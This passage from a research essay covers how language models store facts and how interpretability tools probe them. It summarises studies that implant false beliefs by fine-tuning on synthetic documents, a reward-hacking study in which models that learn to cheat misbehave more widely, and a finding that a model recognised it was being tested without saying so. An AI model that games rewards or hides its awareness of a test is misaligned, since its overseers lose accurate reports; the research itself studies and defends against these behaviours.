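Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) give direct evidence in *The Reversal Curse* that models can store one fact as two entries. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When it had learned a fact with the name first and had to supply the name from the description, it was right about 0% of the time, and the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the same data. Larger models did no better. Rewording each fact 30 times didn't help, and neither did adding other facts in both orders, which might have taught the model that such sentences can be reversed.

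The same asymmetry seems to occur with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This comparison is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training data, and its developers may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals. But models without such training showed the same pattern.

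If "A is B" is an identity, "B is A" follows by logic alone. When Berglund and colleagues put the fact in the prompt, GPT-3 reversed it almost perfectly, and even its smallest version, with 350 million parameters, got at least 96.7% right. These results suggest that the models don't lack this simple relation altogether, even though training on a fact did not store its reverse.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that this happens because each weight update on "A is B" makes B easier to predict from A, but doesn't necessarily make A easier to predict from B, even if that would be useful later. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model, in which training only on forward facts leaves the weights needed for the reverse facts at zero. The explanation also fits ROME's account of memory, since a matrix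 that turns the key for "Space Needle" into information about Seattle doesn't thereby turn "Seattle" into information about the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues point out that changing both directions takes two edits, and *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, makes the same point about Apple and its chief executive, then Tim Cook.

If the training objective causes the reversal curse, changing the objective should reduce it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in a text, got about 80% right on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within each name in their normal order. These models did far better on reversed questions.

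But a model that answers in both directions may still store each direction as a separate fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared several training methods that reduce the reversal curse. The methods worked only if training explicitly required the model to predict the first term as well as the second. Probes and distances between activations suggested that the models stored the forward and reverse facts separately. If so, editing one direction should leave the other unchanged, although the model's ordinary answers don't show that the facts are stored separately.

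### Changing a fact by changing what the model reads

Since models can so easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, we would expect its other consequences to follow more easily too. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, beat every method that changed the weights. For LLaMA, it scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME. Even with this prompt, GPT-3 got only about a third of the logical consequences right in two of the three sets of edits, partly because it often declined to answer.

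Training a model on many documents is another way to change a fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with prompting and with AlphaEdit, a newer weight-editing method. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For the document method, a language model wrote a detailed description of a world where the false fact is true, and then 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these documents, mixed with ordinary web pages.

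One of the false facts was that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F rather than 350 °F. To test whether it affected answers on related tasks, the researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. With both the documents and the prompts, the model's answers fitted the false facts, except for some of the least plausible ones. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest.

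This comparison is the best evidence that crude edits explain many of the earlier failures. All three methods started from the same model, and prompting produced the right consequences. It would not have done so if the model had lacked any connection between an oven's temperature and its maintenance costs.

Slocum and colleagues challenged models that had been given a false fact, either in a prompt or by training on documents. They told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, or had another model argue with it over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the false fact, while most of the models trained on documents kept it and sometimes argued back. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

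The researchers also looked inside the models. A linear probe trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones usually classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they had replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller Llama model with both true and false implanted facts, could still pick out most of the false ones, but not the most plausible ones. This probe may have picked up on the style of the documents, which contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages do, so its success doesn't show that the model disbelieves the false facts.

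### Who works out the consequences?

This is a flawed test of revision because the descriptions used to write the documents already included implications of the false facts. The model that wrote the documents may therefore have done some of the reasoning. Llama could have learned about bakeries' higher maintenance costs from the documents and stored that as another fact. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents spread a fact much better than paraphrases of a single description, perhaps because variety helps a model connect the fact to others, or because varied documents mention more of its consequences.

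Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, avoid much of this problem. They trained a single model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, each time stating the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new false facts there that the training documents hadn't covered. On simple questions, the original model used the new fact without mentioning the prompt in 9% of its answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. For most kinds of fact, the trained model drew causal consequences and made estimates from the new fact nearly as often as a model trained on documents about that fact. Since it had read no documents about the new facts, it must have worked out these consequences from what it already knew.

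The original model could often do this too, but its answers almost always mentioned that the prompt had supplied the fact, which counted as a failure. The training may have changed how the model describes the fact in its answers more than how it reasons from it. Using a method that translates activations into words, Sutradhar and Roger also found that words like "false" and "wrong" came up no more often for the new false facts than for true ones. But under pressure, the model abandoned these facts more readily than a model trained on documents about them.

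A second edit could show whether a model stores a consequence as a separate fact. Suppose a researcher trains a model on documents that place the Eiffel Tower in Rome but never mention Italy, and the model then answers that the tower is in Italy. She could next edit the model so that it places Rome in Spain. If the model gets the tower's country from its city, it should now answer "Spain" without further training about the tower. If it stored "Italy" as a separate fact about the tower, it should still answer "Italy".

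### An inverse-cube law of gravity

Slocum and colleagues also tried to implant a false law of nature, that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The model used the new law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked the model to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. Other implanted claims that contradicted basic knowledge were similarly fragile, and probes could distinguish them from true ones.

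This fragility could arise because the model represents relations between facts. Under an inverse-cube law, planets would have no stable orbits, and the slightest disturbance would send the Earth spiralling into the sun or out into space. A model that connects gravity with orbits might therefore reject such a law. But the model was also trained on countless statements of the inverse-square law, and 40,000 documents may not be enough to outweigh them. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing false facts that contradict the same number of sentences in the training text but have very different numbers of consequences.

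What a model says about a changed fact can also be a poor guide to how later training will affect it. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Models that learn to do this in training can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, apparently because they associate such cheating with bad behaviour in general. Telling a model during that training that the exploits are acceptable prevents this. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same effect by first training models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models did describe it more favourably, but they still misbehaved widely after learning to cheat. Training on documents could predictably add new associations but did not easily override old ones.

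## Could interpretability find a lawlike relation that nobody specified in advance?

A researcher who tests whether a model infers the Eiffel Tower's country from its city already knows that the two are related. Most tests of what a network represents also start with something the researcher has specified. A probe needs a quantity to predict, and an interchange intervention needs a hypothesis about which variables the network computes. Even symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, needs someone to choose which quantities can appear in it.

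This limits what the tests can find. A network that fails a test for one rule may have learned a different one. Testing only for a force would have missed the ellipse in the orbit predictor that saw 100 positions. And if a network passes, researchers learn only about the circumstances they thought to include. Nanda and colleagues discovered the clock network's circles by studying its weights, but that network had a single small task. In a large language model, researchers need a way to find out what to look for.

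### Splitting activations into features

Single neurons are a difficult place to start because many of them respond to several things. Anthropic (2023) describes a neuron in an image network that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept by a combination of neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It has a long list of features, usually many more than the activation has dimensions, and each feature has a direction **d**ᵢ of length 1. For an activation **h**, the autoencoder calculates a strength *f*ᵢ for every feature, which is either zero or positive, and rebuilds the activation as a sum:

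**ĥ** = **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

Training adjusts the features to minimise

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises using many features at once, so most strengths are zero for any given activation. λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They label each feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

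Feature labels can be misleading. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a feature that researchers thought meant "God" might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, and different teams got different features from the same model.

Even a perfectly labeled list of features would not show how the features are related. It might include "copper", "coin" and "conducts electricity" without showing which of these the model uses to infer the others. Researchers can count how often two features are active together, but this would not pick out the lawlike relations, because "copper" and "coin" also occur together even though no law requires coins to be made of copper.

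The penalty on strengths can also hide the relation between a general concept and a specific one. Suppose a model represents copper as **m** + **c**, where **m** stands for being a metal, **c** stands for what is special about copper, and the two directions are perpendicular with length 1. An autoencoder with a feature for each direction needs a total strength of 2 to rebuild this activation. A single feature along **m** + **c** rebuilds it just as accurately with a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the single feature, and the "metal" feature stays inactive for copper while still responding to less common metals. Researchers call this feature absorption. Someone who used these features to study how the model applies "metals conduct electricity" would see copper as an apparent exception, although the model represents copper as a metal.

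Another fault is feature splitting. A larger autoencoder may replace the "metal" feature with separate features for metal in kitchens, in jewellery and in engineering. The model's single rule about metals would then look like three rules, so the number of rules researchers find depends partly on the autoencoder's size.

### Tracing a circuit on one prompt

Circuit tracing adds the links between features. Anthropic researchers used it to study how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. They replace the model's feed-forward networks with an approximation made of sparse features, and add a correction for whatever the approximation misses on that prompt. They also hold fixed which earlier tokens the model draws on. The input to a feature *j* is then a simple sum:

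*z*ⱼ = *c*ⱼ + *f*₁*w*₁ⱼ + *f*₂*w*₂ⱼ + …

Here *w*₁ⱼ is how much one unit of feature 1 adds to the input of feature *j*, and *c*ⱼ is a constant. The product *f*₁*w*₁ⱼ is the strength of the link between the two features. Researchers draw the strongest links as a graph that leads from the words of the prompt to the answer.

Suppose a feature that favours temperatures near 1,000 °C is active whenever its input is above zero, and that its input is the sum of other features' contributions and a constant of −2.5. On "Copper melts at", the "copper" feature contributes 2 and the "melts" feature contributes 1.2, so the input is 0.7 and the feature is active. On "Copper conducts", only the "copper" feature contributes, so the input is −0.5 and the feature is inactive.

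Suppose a feature for enormous pressure would contribute −3 if it were active. It doesn't appear in the graph for "Copper melts at", because an inactive feature's links have a strength of zero. The graph therefore shows the features that produced the answer but omits inactive ones that would have prevented it. A relation's range of counterfactual robustness depends on these missing links. Researchers can look up the weights of inactive features, but there may be millions of such features, and mentioning pressure might also change which tokens the model draws on.

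### From one prompt to many

Finding a relation that holds across prompts would require comparing many graphs. Researchers could trace the model's answers about copper pans, wires and statues and look for steps that all the graphs share. They could then add circumstances to the prompts, such as "it is Tuesday" or "the pressure is enormous", and record which ones disrupt the shared steps. The result might be a summary such as "the copper feature promotes answers near 1,084 unless the pressure feature is active". Researchers would have drawn this summary from the network rather than from a physics textbook, and they could test it with interchange interventions.

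The test would have to use new prompts, because a wide search turns up some patterns by chance. If researchers check 10,000 candidate relations with a method that wrongly accepts 1% of them, about 100 false ones will pass. In 2009 neuroscientists demonstrated the problem by showing photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of comparisons found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) warns that sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Researchers therefore need to compare their results with those from an untrained network, as they do for causal abstraction.

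Comparing graphs across prompts also requires parts that play the same role in each prompt. Absorption and splitting make this difficult with learned features, which is one reason several groups returned to neurons in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features, and they built a circuit-tracing method that uses neurons directly.

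In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers were wrong to think of neurons as hopelessly mixed. The cat-and-car neuron, for example, responds to pointed, V-shaped outlines, including foxes' faces and some flames. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a sample from that same model.

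These numbers depend on what counts as a single meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata is too quick to say that a neuron has only one, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. One of Cammarata's neurons first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". This makes sense as a history of the neuron, but "iy" and "diy" are related by spelling, so a link through such a neuron may not be a relation among concepts at all.

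Looking at what a neuron does, as well as what activates it, helps with this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" when a text is about either of two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap explain in the second part that a neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by how active it is, so its output has the same direction in every prompt. This makes graphs easier to compare.

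Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) come closest so far to the comparison across prompts in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They traced each neuron's circuits across many texts and grouped the circuits by the neuron's role. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. A model that read the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. Such a description applies beyond the examples it came from, as a description of a lawlike relation would also have to.

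But each description is about one neuron, and a relation may involve many. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a small study of 23 open models, found that larger models need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Nanda worries about combinations of neurons. In an example reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. A thousand neurons form almost 500,000 pairs, and a defeater could depend on any of them.

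### Searching for a concept by its shape

Researchers can search for a concept in a network without listing all the network's parts. They write down constraints on how the concept must relate to everything else, then look for a part of the network that obeys them. Kaarel Hänni describes this as searching for a concept by its shape. It resembles Sellars's view that a word's role in a set of laws distinguishes it from other words.

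Hänni's main example is a method for finding truth that Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. It uses pairs of statements such as *x*⁺, "copper conducts electricity", and *x*⁻, "copper does not conduct electricity". A probe gives each statement a value between 0 and 1:

*p*(*x*) = σ(**w** · **h**(*x*) + *b*)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into that range. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

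[*p*(*x*⁺) + *p*(*x*⁻) − 1]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first term requires a statement and its negation to have values that add up to 1. The second rules out the trivial solution of giving everything 0.5, because values of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the average activation of each group of statements, because otherwise a probe could succeed by detecting the word "not". They trained the probe without labels for which statements were true, but the direction it found matched the truth fairly well.

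The constraints alone can't explain this success. There are 2ⁿ ways to label one statement in each of *n* pairs true, and every one of them can bring the loss close to zero. In a space of 8,000 dimensions, a linear probe can generally produce any of these labelings for up to about 4,000 pairs. Most of them would fail on new statements, but some would not. Negating a statement also tends to reverse whether most people believe it, whether the narrator believes it, and whether it is true in the story. Swapping all the probe's values leaves the loss unchanged, so the researcher can't tell from the loss which end of the direction means "true".

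Adding constraints removes some of these solutions. A statement "*x* and *y*" can't be true unless *x* is, which means that

*p*(*x* and *y*) · [1 − *p*(*x*)] = 0

A direction for falsehood breaks this rule, since "copper conducts electricity and wood conducts electricity" is false although its first half is true. Hänni proposes a similar constraint for modus ponens, the inference from "*x*" and "if *x* then *y*" to "*y*":

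*p*(*x*) · *p*(if *x* then *y*) · [1 − *p*(*y*)] = 0

He extends the idea to probabilities, where the chance of *x* should equal the chance of "*x* and *y*" plus the chance of "*x* and not *y*". He also points out that ordinary language blurs the difference between "if *x* then *y*" and "suppose *x*; then *y*", so a model may not treat such sentences as the logic requires.

Logical constraints alone cannot single out the truth, however. There are eight ways to assign true and false to the statements *x*, *y* and "*x* and *y*", and four of them are logically consistent. Those four include every combination of truth values for *x* and *y*, so a consistent story in which copper melts at 900 °C satisfies the constraints as well as the true one does. Researchers could add material inferences, such as the one from copper to its melting point, but then they would be specifying the relation they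 had hoped to find.

Another of Hänni's proposals avoids this, at least for physics. In a network that predicts how a physical system will move, one could search for any quantity that stays constant over time but differs between starting states. The researcher doesn't have to know that energy exists. Several answers would still be possible, because if energy and momentum stay constant, so do the square of energy and any combination of the two. Hänni suggests looking for quantities that are uncorrelated with one another, and asks whether the search would find familiar quantities or only combinations of them. The search might also find a quantity that the network doesn't use. In Liao and Cao's pendulum network, the search could have found energy, which was present in the activations but had no effect on the predicted motion.

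### Do networks contain explanations?

All of these methods rely on the assumption that a network contains something worth finding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend this assumption as the Explanatory View Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. Their argument starts from compression, as when a long table of a pendulum's positions can be reproduced from its equation of motion and starting conditions. Training data contain regularities of this kind because the world does, and a network generalises to new cases by learning some of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an ideal account of the resulting computations the network's "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is faithful to it if the explanation's steps closely match the network's activations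 at each layer.

This standard is useful because it allows a description to be wrong even if it predicts every answer correctly. A list of sentences would be wrong in this way for Evans's second speaker. But an explanation of why a network gives its answers need not explain the things the answers are about. A faithful account of the orbit predictor that fits ellipses would not mention gravity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks have memorised answers or rely on faulty heuristics, and a faithful account of such a network would be a list.

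Their definition of faithfulness also applies only to a given range of data, whereas lawlike relations extend to cases outside it. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the sun always had the same pull at a given distance. An account of their network in which the force depends on the sun's mass could match the activations just as well as one in which it doesn't. The two accounts would give different predictions for a heavier sun, and only an experiment outside the original data could decide between them.

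Besides, a network's own equations match its activations perfectly without helping anyone understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore need a further conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They argue that interpretability can't succeed unless this is true. The network that learned multiplication on a clock supports the conjecture, since it looked disordered until researchers arranged the numbers by exponent. The hundreds of rough rules that Llama uses for arithmetic are less encouraging, because people can understand each rule but it's not obvious that anyone can understand what they all do together.

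### Translating activations into text

Two leading research teams have since given up a complete account of a model's mechanisms as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team now prefers work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers learn less from reading their output. A complete account has also proved difficult to produce, whereas translating activations into text is working better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, though Lindsey's team doesn't consider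 them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model they are studying. The first, the verbalizer *V*, turns an activation into a passage of text. The second, the reconstructor *R*, has to rebuild the activation from the text alone. They train both to make the error as small as possible:

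‖**h** − *R*(*V*(**h**))‖²

A passage that leaves out something important will usually lead to a worse reconstruction, so it has to carry information about the activation. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but didn't mention it. The researchers then confirmed the findings with other methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler tool that uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation.

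Researchers could use such tools to find candidate relations that nobody had thought to test. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the word "Texas" appears in translations of its activations. A researcher would then have a candidate for the middle step without having guessed it. She could test it by swapping Texas for California, as in the interventions described earlier. If the same kind of step appeared for hundreds of other questions, she would have a candidate for a general relation.

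A translation that states a law would be much weaker evidence. Suppose the text for "The copper coin fell into the fire" includes the words "copper melts at 1,084 °C". The verbalizer is a copy of a model that can already produce this fact, so it may have added it, just as a powerful probe may compute a quantity itself. Omissions are hard to interpret too. The reconstructor can also supply the melting point, so the text can leave it out even if the activation contains it. To check where the number comes from, a researcher could train another copy of the model on documents in which copper melts at 900 °C, and translate that copy's activations with the original verbalizer. If the text then included 900 °C, the number must have come from the activation.

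Even then, the text would describe one activation on one prompt, whereas a tacit rule lies in the network's weights. A model could have such a rule without its activations ever containing a statement of it.

The reconstructor might be more useful than the translations for finding out when a relation holds. A researcher could take the text for a prompt about striking a match, add "the match is wet", and let the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. The difference between the two is a change that she can add to the model's own activation:

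**h**′ = **h** + *R*(edited text) − *R*(original text)

If the model stops predicting a flame after this change, but still predicts one when the researcher adds "it is Tuesday", its answers respond to the right circumstances. The reconstructor might have inserted "the match will not light" along with the wetness, so she would also have to ask about something else that depends on the wetness, such as whether the matchbox is damp. The method would not require a separate probe for each circumstance, and another language model could propose thousands of circumstances that she would not have thought of.
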